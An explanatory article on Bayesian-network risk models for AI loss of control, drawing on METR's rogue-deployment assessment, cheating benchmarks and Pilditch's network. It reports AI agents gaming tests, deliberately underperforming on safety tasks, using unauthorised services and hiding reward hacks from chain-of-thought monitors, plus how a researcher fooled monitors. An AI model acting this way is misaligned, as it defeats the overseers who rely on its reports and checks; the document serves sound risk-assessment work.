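# Bayesian networks for estimating the probability of AI loss of control from capability, propensity and oversight measurements

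## Loss of control, surrogate measures and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, joined by arrows and backed by tables of probabilities. An analyst can use it to calculate how likely each value of one quantity is, given what is known about the others. Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s, and engineers use it to estimate the risk of failures too rare to measure by counting. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the techniques that AI developers and regulators could adopt from older safety-critical industries.

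Assessors might use a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that people lose control of a powerful AI system. There is no series of past cases from which to calculate how often this happens, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Assessors can, however, measure what a model can do (its capability), what it tends to do when it could do otherwise (its propensity), and how well people and monitors would catch and stop it (oversight). Each of these is relevant to the probability of losing control, but estimating that probability from them requires a model of how they fit together.

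### Which event gets the probability

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. This is close to the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs, but other official texts define it differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill in the US Senate covers, among much else, any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming".

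A probability of loss of control is meaningless until someone chooses between these definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describe a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, while the Safety Report's definition excludes it because the user had no trouble regaining control. The probability of at least one loss of control somewhere in the world next year is therefore practically 100% under the literal reading of the Code and an open question under the Safety Report's definition.

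Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed these 12 by severity (how many people the event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and divided the range into three degrees.

| Degree | Harm and recovery | Boundary | Example |
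|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage | An AI agent buys something without the user's consent |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, containable at high cost | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take it offline |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

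The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell under bounded loss of control and four under strict. None was a deviation, which is their main reason for excluding deviations from the term "loss of control".

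Stix and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries are rough. Dollar damage is a proxy for both severity and persistence, and each scenario has the same dollar figure on both axes, so the second axis adds no information. The count of eight to four reflects only what people have written about in detail, so it doesn't show which degree is more likely, and Stix and colleagues offer no probabilities. The scheme does put the degrees in order. Every strict loss of control is also at least a bounded one in severity, so the probability of "strict" can never exceed the probability of "bounded or worse", and an assessor who quotes a single number has to say which of the two it is. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the study, recommends that lawmakers also specify which degree they mean, because different degrees call for different legal obligations.

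*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the Safety Report's definition differently, separating cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. The first kind calls for an emergency plan, but no response plan can help with the second, so the only useful work is done beforehand.

To define the event, assessors must specify more than the degree of loss of control. They must also say whether it has to happen through the system's own actions, as in the scenarios that the Safety Report analyses, or whether handing over control gradually and willingly also counts, as it does in the Singapore Consensus. They need a time limit too. For AI that developers use inside their own companies, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats control as lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or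 halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. A usable target might then be that, within twelve months of release, some deployment of this model reaches at least bounded loss of control through the model's own actions. Two assessors who disagree about the probability of this target are at least estimating the same thing.

### Surrogates, and the example of core damage

A surrogate is a measurable quantity that stands in for a harm nobody can observe or count directly. Nuclear regulation has the best-documented example. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying of cancer. The NRC has put the cancer death risk from all other causes at about 2 in 1,000 per year, so the plant's limit is about 2 in a million per year.

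No one could check this limit by counting deaths, because among 100,000 neighbours it amounts to one extra death in five years, against roughly a thousand cancer deaths from other causes in the same period. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) calls direct measurement "bordering on practically infeasible". The NRC's staff therefore chose an event earlier in the chain, core damage, which means severe damage to the fuel in the reactor.

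White retraces how they found the number. From a detailed risk study of the Surry plant in Virginia they took the worst accident for long-term health, one that would give a person living nearby a 4 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer later. They then assumed that all core damage leads to a release that bad, as if the containment building never held. Dividing the limit by this chance gives the highest tolerable frequency of core damage:

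0.000002 ÷ 0.004 = 0.0005 per year

The staff rounded this down to 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

White criticises the calculation for treating one accident as if it dominated the risk, when that accident contributed only about 0.2% of the cancer risk at Surry. The calculation is unrealistic in this respect, but its upper limit still holds. If no accident carries more than a 4 in 1,000 chance of death, the total risk cannot exceed the frequency of core damage times 0.004, whichever accidents contribute to it. The surrogate is known to err on the side of overstating the danger.

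The surrogate does not transfer well to other reactor designs, though. The figures are for a large water-cooled reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts. A 5-megawatt microreactor holds several orders of magnitude less radioactive material, so the same frequency of core damage would mean far less harm. In 2024 the commissioners told their staff to write a more flexible requirement into the licensing rule for new reactors. The final rule calls for "comprehensive risk metrics" from applicants, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

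A good surrogate is therefore easier to estimate than the harm, and an explicit figure links the two (here, the 4 in 1,000), so a limit on one can be converted into a limit on the other. It also helps to know whether the resulting estimate is likely to be too high or too low, and which systems the figure applies to.

AI assessors can easily measure many quantities, but nobody can say how much a change in one of them, such as a ten-point gain on a test of hacking skill, raises the probability of losing control. Touzet and colleagues accordingly describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model that developers too often present as its output. It is also unclear whether AI tests overstate or understate the risk, because some AI models, unlike a reactor core under inspection, recognise a test and behave differently in it.

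Researchers have begun to look for the missing link by experiment. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reports a test of whether a "LoC score" predicts failures in contained simulations, where AI systems can, for example, pursue hidden objectives or cooperate to get around a restriction. The simulations are necessary because real loss of control "cannot be safely observed". But a simulated failure is also a surrogate, though one closer to the harm, and inferring real-world loss of control from it still requires judgement.

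### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells an assessor how far to change a probability when evidence comes in. The probability of a claim before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that a model would disable its monitoring if it had the chance, and that a suspicious test result is ten times more probable from a model of that sort than from any other:

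Prior: probability 1%, so odds of 1 to 99.
Posterior: odds of 10 to 99, so a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

The claim thus remains improbable despite fairly strong evidence, because it was so improbable at the start. An assessor who started at 20% would have reached about 71% on the same result. Evidence against the claim works the same way, with a ratio below 1.

Suppose a second test also comes out suspicious and, taken alone, also has a ratio of 10. We can multiply again only if the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. The odds are then 100 to 99, and the probability is just above 50%. But if the second test only rewords the first, so that any model that fails one fails both, its result adds no information. Its ratio given the first result is then 1, and the probability stays at 9%. The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference between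 9% and 50% comes entirely from an assumption about how the tests depend on each other. With a dozen tests, there are many such assumptions to keep track of.

### What a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network represents uncertain quantities and how they depend on each other. Each quantity is a node with a list of possible states, such as "yes" and "no". An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first, which is called its parent. Arrows often run from cause to effect, though the mathematics does not require it. Following the arrows from a node must never lead back to that node.

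Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its states for each combination of its parents' states. A node without parents just has a prior. Together the tables fix the probability of every possible combination of states:

P(x1, ..., xn) = product of P(xi | parents of xi), taken over all nodes i = 1, ..., n

The formula, called the factorisation, greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Ten yes-or-no quantities can combine in 1,024 ways, and describing them without any structure takes 1,023 probabilities. If no node has more than two parents, 40 are enough.

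The NRC's calculation fits into a network of three nodes in a row: core damage (D), a large release of radioactive material (R), and the later death of a given neighbour from that release (F). The probability that all three happen in a year is

P(D, R, F) = P(D) × P(R | D) × P(F | R) = 0.0001 × 1 × 0.004 = 0.0000004

This is a fifth of the permitted 2 in a million, and the margin comes from the staff's rounding down. The 1 in the middle is their assumption that containment always fails. The NRC has a separate objective that containment should fail in fewer than one in ten cases of core damage, and replacing the 1 with 0.1 cuts the result to a tenth without changing the other tables. Leaving out an arrow from D to F also assumes that, once we know whether there was a large release, knowing the state of the core adds no information about the neighbour. Anyone who doubts the result can look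 for the table entry or missing arrow they disagree with.

In a network for AI, loss of control could be a node with capability, propensity and oversight as its parents. If each parent has two states, the node's table has eight rows, one for every combination. The node might have three states (none, bounded, strict) to distinguish degrees of loss of control. A test score would be a child of the capability it measures, since the capability produces the score. Given a score, we can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of the capability, reasoning against the direction of the arrow, and then use the tables to update the probability of loss of control.

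A Bayesian network gives a result even when the probabilities in its tables are poor estimates. Reactor analysts can fill many of their tables from records of equipment failures, but for loss of control the most important rows describe events that have never happened. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, conclude that assessors of advanced AI should work with coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than precise probabilities. Analysts can use such bands in a Bayesian network by running it with the top and bottom of each band, but the resulting range may be very wide.

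A network of this kind also doesn't estimate risk as engineers define it, which includes the size of the harm as well as its probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a related model that infers hidden risk states from an AI system's observed behaviour, defines risk as the expected harm over a stated period. To calculate that from a probability of loss of control, an assessor has to assign a severity to each degree of loss of control. Severities in the 12 scenarios of Stix and colleagues range from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

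Simpler methods can use the same measurements. A dashboard shows them side by side and leaves the reader to weigh them. The "risk report card" of Wisakanto and colleagues resembles a dashboard, although it also adds up the estimates. A composite score, such as the LoC score, combines the measurements into a single number that need not be a probability. A rule-based trigger requires a fixed action, such as halting deployment, as soon as specified measurements cross set thresholds.

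## What capability, propensity and oversight tests measure

To use a test score in a Bayesian network, rather than just show it on a dashboard, an analyst has to name the hidden state the score is evidence for, such as "this model could keep a copy of itself running unnoticed", and judge how often the test gives false positives and false negatives. Evaluators now know a good deal about how their tests can mislead, but much less about how often they do.

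### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used all three kinds of evidence to assess the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts), and told METR how its staff used and monitored the agents.

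METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about one event, a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence under the headings of a criminal investigation, which correspond closely to capability, propensity and oversight.

| METR's heading | Corresponds to | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
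| Means | Capability | What harmful actions could the agents take? | Strong at software work, much weaker at stealth and strategy |
| Motive | Propensity | Would they attempt such actions? | They often overstep limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no serious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | Oversight | Could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards? | Monitors caught many cases, but their quality varied and a skilled person could defeat them |

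METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but could not have made them highly robust, hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Because the company could regain control without much difficulty, a small rogue deployment is an event that comes before loss of control in the chain, just as core damage comes before a radioactive release in a reactor accident.

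METR stated its conclusion in words and attached no probability to it. One reader may take "plausibly" to mean 10% and another 60%, so an analyst has to supply a number to use the finding in a network. The finding is also likely to go out of date quickly, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

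The companies had no right to approve the published report, but any of them could have left the pilot without the public knowing, and they could redact their own confidential information. METR mentioned redactions only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. These conditions are more likely to have made the published evidence look too reassuring than too alarming.

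### Capability

A capability test gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds. METR summarises many such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For loss of control, the hidden state of interest is narrower than general skill, namely whether the model could carry out every step of something like a rogue deployment, including avoiding detection.

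METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did far worse when it wasn't. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video about the findings, gives two examples of the weaker results. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 four days of internet access and $5,000, and told it to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four attempts. Anthropic's best internal models also scored close to chance when they had to tell 16 effective plans for getting past the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. A single capability score would have hidden this difference between coding and strategy, and METR's conclusion largely rests on it.

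The difference may be shrinking. Google tests its models for stealth and situational awareness, partly to find out whether they could evade monitors on tasks that need difficult reasoning (Google DeepMind, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, 2026). In October 2026 the company reported that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the level at which a model might undermine or evade human oversight without added safeguards (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*).

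A capability test overstates a model's ability if the model cheats and nobody notices. Cheating that evaluators notice can also make the result unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's time horizon for the model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. METR regarded neither figure as reliable. The test was also short of hard tasks, since only five of its 228 were designed to take a person 16 hours or more.

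Capability tests understate a model's ability when it does less than it could. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on capabilities. Zvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the other. OpenAI had first noticed the problem in its researchers' ordinary work, where the model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to hold back. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model was acting strategically, and that it may find such tasks dubious and not want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, an assessor who saw only the safety version would have underestimated the model's performance by more than a third.

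It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a model held back on a test. OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* suggests that the model detected a test and held back. That is possible, but the evaluators also used different tests, which could explain the disagreement just as well.

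### Propensity

A propensity test gives a model the chance to misbehave and counts how often it does. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such tests on 1 December 2026. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

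These rates depend heavily on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of any model on CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, but still cheated 11% of the time. Grok's rate was 78%. The two tests put these models in roughly the same order, but the rates differ. Task difficulty has an even larger effect. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

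Even a low rate of cheating matters if an agent gets many chances. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has about a 55% probability (1 − 0.992^100) of cheating at least once in 100 independent chances.

METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations, and relied more on incidents from company publications, private reports and its own evaluations. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it did to conceal this. In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, Opus 4.6 had to use a particular account to reach another AI model, but the account had run out of credit, so the model searched the internet for a free AI service and used that instead. So an agent that needs more computing power to finish its work has an ordinary reason to take some without permission.

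Whether cheating is evidence of anything worse is disputed. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan argues that cheating when little is at stake points to larger problems when the stakes are higher. An experiment at Anthropic supports this only in part. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model cheated constantly on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere. It refused to help with terrorism or to escape to the open internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

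How relevant a cheating rate is to a network therefore depends on how loss of control would happen. If agents overstep because they are trying to complete a task, as in METR's incidents, the rate measures something close to the cause. It is much weaker evidence about a model that seeks power for its own long-term goals.

Propensity tests can overstate the danger by giving a model more incentive to misbehave than real work would, for instance by setting an impossible task. They can also understate it by missing cases of misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its hacking tests and found attempts by every model it examined. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some attempts. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so their answers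 could not replace monitoring.

### Oversight

An oversight test presents monitors or human reviewers with staged or real misbehaviour and records how much of it they catch. The hidden state is the probability that they would notice a real attempt in time to stop it. This depends on a company's whole set-up as well as on the model, so the same model can be overseen well at one company and poorly at another.

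For its report, METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks to act as a misaligned model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But he could plan in private, while the most capable models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. METR judged that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes, and that defeating them would therefore be very hard for the models of the time. Taken at face value, his success makes the oversight look less effective than it was against those models.

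The researcher thought the monitoring was unlikely to catch any particular rogue action, but a model would need many such actions to achieve much, and he expected the model to be caught within days, or weeks at most. An analyst who enters the detection rate for a single action as the rate for a whole rogue deployment would greatly underestimate how effective oversight is.

The opposite error, missing a violation, is more dangerous. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full reasoning. OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the percentages may be imprecise, but they are still evidence against assuming that a monitor with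 more information is a better one. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Tests with staged violations can overstate how well oversight works, because a real attempt may be harder to spot than the examples evaluators thought of.

Another test measures how well a model can control its chain of thought, which much of this monitoring relies on. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities instructed models to keep certain words or topics out of their reasoning and recorded how often they succeeded. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning will struggle to hide a plan there. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (March 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time in long chains of thought and that most models stayed below 10%. However, Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's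 Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning unusually well, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

Some evidence about oversight is a description of a rule rather than a rate. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to a model's weights, the files an agent would need to copy the model elsewhere. Analysts have to judge how much such a rule lowers the probability of a successful attempt to copy the model.

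### Evaluation awareness

All of these tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In the most direct recent measurement, from OpenAI, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the written reasoning of six models in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in roughly similar situations from real programming work. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a possible test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

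All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Success depended on what a model believed the test was for. Runs in which it guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate fell to 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions.

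An earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found the opposite effect. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes how the researchers edited models' reasoning directly in 2025. Removing remarks about being in a test led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding them led to less. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different tests, and a model can behave differently depending on what each test appears to reward. But an assessor can't tell from them whether awareness of being tested makes measured misbehaviour too high or too low.

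OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that, in the 2026 study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The tests may therefore still show which of two models does better, even when both measured rates are wrong.

Measurements of evaluation awareness are uncertain because they mostly count a model's written remarks about being tested. Between 16% and 43% of OpenAI's test runs contained no such remark. The models' behaviour in these runs would be especially informative if they took the runs for real work, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

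### Why the three families are not independent

The evidence does not support estimating capability, propensity and oversight separately and then multiplying the estimates, largely because capability affects the other two measurements. OpenAI finds that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in simulated tools and data, so a newer model may detect that a test is artificial when an older one did not. More capable models can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

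The strength of oversight also depends on the model being overseen. Anthropic's monitors were adequate in March 2026 partly because the models were bad at exploiting the monitors' weaknesses. The same monitors would be less effective against a model that was better at strategy.

AISI found that more capable models were not clearly more or less prone to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Training also creates a separate dependence, because it can remove the visible signs of misconduct without stopping the misconduct.

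Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

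Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, of which the model mentioned 89. If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end, of which the model mentioned 80. An assessor who counted only the mentions would have seen hacking fall by about 10% when it actually rose by about a quarter. The training would have made the propensity measurement look better while weakening oversight. Google says it avoids training its models directly against its monitors for this reason.

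This makes a very low cheating rate difficult to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test, but OpenAI also saw increased evaluation awareness in the model. It may cheat less than its rivals, or it may be better at recognising when it is being tested. METR raised this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest cheating rate of any model it had publicly tested. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, since more serious misconduct would probably have been visible too. It wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

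## Building the network: arrows, necessary conditions and common causes

Capability, propensity and oversight affect one another, so an analyst estimating the probability of loss of control has to decide which quantities depend directly on which. T. D. Pilditch did this in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (2022) for the most severe case, an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pilditch takes AGI to mean a system capable enough for people to worry that it might have the wrong goals (be misaligned) and get around human control.

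Pilditch wrote the post for the Future Fund's Worldview Prize, a competition on AI risk, and put it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 November 2022, according to a later, amended version. Pilditch specialises in modelling complex inference problems and disclaims any expertise in AI. The post predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT by a month, so its numbers are old, and many of the inputs come from other people's reports. But it contains every table in the network, so a reader can follow the whole calculation.

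### Eleven nodes

Each node is a claim that is either true or false. Five nodes have no parents, and Pilditch gave each a prior for 2070.

| Root node | Claim | Prior for 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The computing power and money for an AGI are available | 65% |
| Design | A workable design exists, for a system that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| Opacity | The people deploying the AGI cannot see what it is capable of | 50% |
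| System blindness | They do not understand the surroundings they put it into well enough to notice misuse | 40% |
| Susceptibility | Those surroundings offer enough levers for a catastrophe | 20% |

The other six nodes depend on these five and on each other. Pilditch borrowed the headings for these six from criminal cases, as METR did in 2026, and added two more because the AI does not exist yet and will be built only if people want to build it.

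| Heading | Node | Parents | Main table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Misaligned goals | Design, system blindness | With a design: 80% if people are blind to the system, 60% if not. Without one: 0% |
| Opportunity | Circumventing control | Design, system blindness | The same as for misaligned goals |
| Means | Sufficient power | Design, susceptibility | 100% if both are true, otherwise 0% |
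| Incentive | People want to build and deploy the AGI | Opacity, misaligned goals, circumventing control, sufficient power | 80% if the dangers are hidden, 1% if people can see that it is both misaligned and uncontrollable |
| Existence | Someone builds the AGI | Feasibility, design, incentive | With feasibility and a design: 95% with an incentive, 50% without. Otherwise 0% |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | The five nodes above | If motive, opportunity, means and existence are all true: 95% with an incentive, 10% without. Otherwise 0% |

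Some of the arrows are easier to dispute than the probabilities. For example, an arrow runs from misaligned goals to incentive because Pilditch expects people to lose interest in an AGI they know to be dangerous. No arrow connects opacity with system blindness, so in the network a society that fails to understand its AI systems is no more likely than any other to misunderstand the environments where it deploys them. A reader who finds that implausible can add an arrow, but would also need to supply the probabilities that go with it.

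### The 2070 result by hand

In the network, a catastrophe requires a feasible build, a workable design and a susceptible system. If all three are in place, the AGI has sufficient power, and catastrophe then depends on whether it has misaligned goals, can circumvent control, and is built and deployed.

Misaligned goals and circumvention both depend on system blindness, so the calculation has to take the two cases separately. With blindness (40%) each has a probability of 0.8, and without it (60%) each has a probability of 0.6:

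0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.472

We can multiply 0.8 by 0.8 because no arrow connects the two nodes, so they are independent once we know about the design and the blindness.

The AGI is now dangerous in every respect, and the incentive to build it depends on whether people can tell. The probability of an incentive is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.405. With an incentive, the AGI gets built with probability 0.95 and then causes a catastrophe with probability 0.95. Without one, the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1:

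0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.395

Multiplying everything together gives the probability of a catastrophe by 2070:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 0.016, or about 1.6%

Splitting this result by opacity gives a probability of about 2.9% if people can't see the dangers and about 0.2% if they can. More than nine-tenths of the risk in the network therefore comes from futures in which people build a dangerous AGI without knowing it is dangerous.

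Pilditch reports 1.68%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. Both figures come from a program that, for each year, draws 10,000 sets of inputs from distributions around the central values, runs the network on each set, and records the average and spread of the results. The standard deviation is 14.16 points for each of the five 2070 priors, chosen to cover the range of published opinion, and 5 or 10 points for most of the uncertain table entries. The sampling probably explains why the average is slightly above 1.6%. A probability cannot fall below zero, so draws around a low value such as 20% tend to average slightly more than 20%.

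The spread of 1.25 points measures only uncertainty about the inputs. All 10,000 runs use the same arrows, so if an arrow is missing or reversed, every run contains the same error and the spread does not reflect it.

### The figures if someone builds AGI

An analyst can fix any node of a network at "true" and recalculate the rest. When Pilditch did this with the existence node, the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 rose from 1.68% to 5.32% (±3.42). A catastrophe in this network requires an AGI, so dividing 1.68% by 31.55%, Pilditch's probability that someone builds an AGI by 2070, gives the same 5.32%.

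| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI | 31.55% (±10.02) | 58.12% (±11.63) |
| Catastrophe | 1.68% (±1.25) | 6.53% (±4.32) |
| Catastrophe, given that someone builds AGI | 5.32% (±3.42) | 11.22% (±6.86) |

These estimates date from 2022, and the ones about timing are the most outdated. Pilditch gave AGI only a 5.61% probability by 2043. In the amended version, Pilditch wrote that several inputs, especially the feasibility of building AGI, had probably risen since GPT models began developing so quickly, and kept only the figures that assume AGI exists. Those figures still rest on guesses from 2022 about how opaque AI systems will be and how easily one could reach critical infrastructure.

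The amended version also describes the risk as beginning to rise exponentially, because the conditional figure doubles between 2070 and 2100, and points out that this shape follows from the model and was not entered directly. Pilditch assumed that the inputs rise linearly, and the product of several rising lines curves upwards, so the curve adds no evidence that the danger will accelerate.

### What the common causes do

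The design node is a parent of misaligned goals, circumventing control and sufficient power. It is a common cause because all three are false without a workable design and more likely with one. If three teams each correctly estimated the probability of one of these nodes and a fourth team multiplied their answers, the result would be too low, because multiplying them treats the nodes as independent.

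Misaligned goals: 0.65 × 0.68 = 0.442
Circumventing control: 0.65 × 0.68 = 0.442
Sufficient power: 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13
Product: 0.442 × 0.442 × 0.13 = 0.025

(The 0.68 is the average of 80% and 60%, weighted by the probability of system blindness.) The network's own probability that all three are true is

0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 = 0.061

which is 2.4 times as high. None of the three teams made a mistake. The fourth counted the doubt about the design three times, once in each factor, when it should count only once. System blindness is also a common cause, of two of the nodes, but it hardly matters here. If it did not link them, 0.472 would become 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.462.

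Pilditch warns mainly of the opposite error, in which people overlook a common cause and become too confident, as when an assessor counts a reworded test as new evidence. Both warnings are right, because overlooking a common cause of several pieces of evidence makes a conclusion look too certain, while overlooking a common cause of a disaster's necessary conditions makes the disaster look too unlikely.

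The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes an AI developer whose internal policies shape four controls: how engineers instruct a coding agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code, and when monitors raise an alarm. Over months, staff grant exceptions, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, and together they weaken all four controls. An analyst who treated the controls as independent and multiplied their failure rates would underestimate the probability that all four fail. In a Bayesian network, policy drift would be one node with an arrow to each control.

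### Carlsmith's single chain

Pilditch's main point of comparison is Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith split the same kind of catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and are strategically aware | 65% |
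| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

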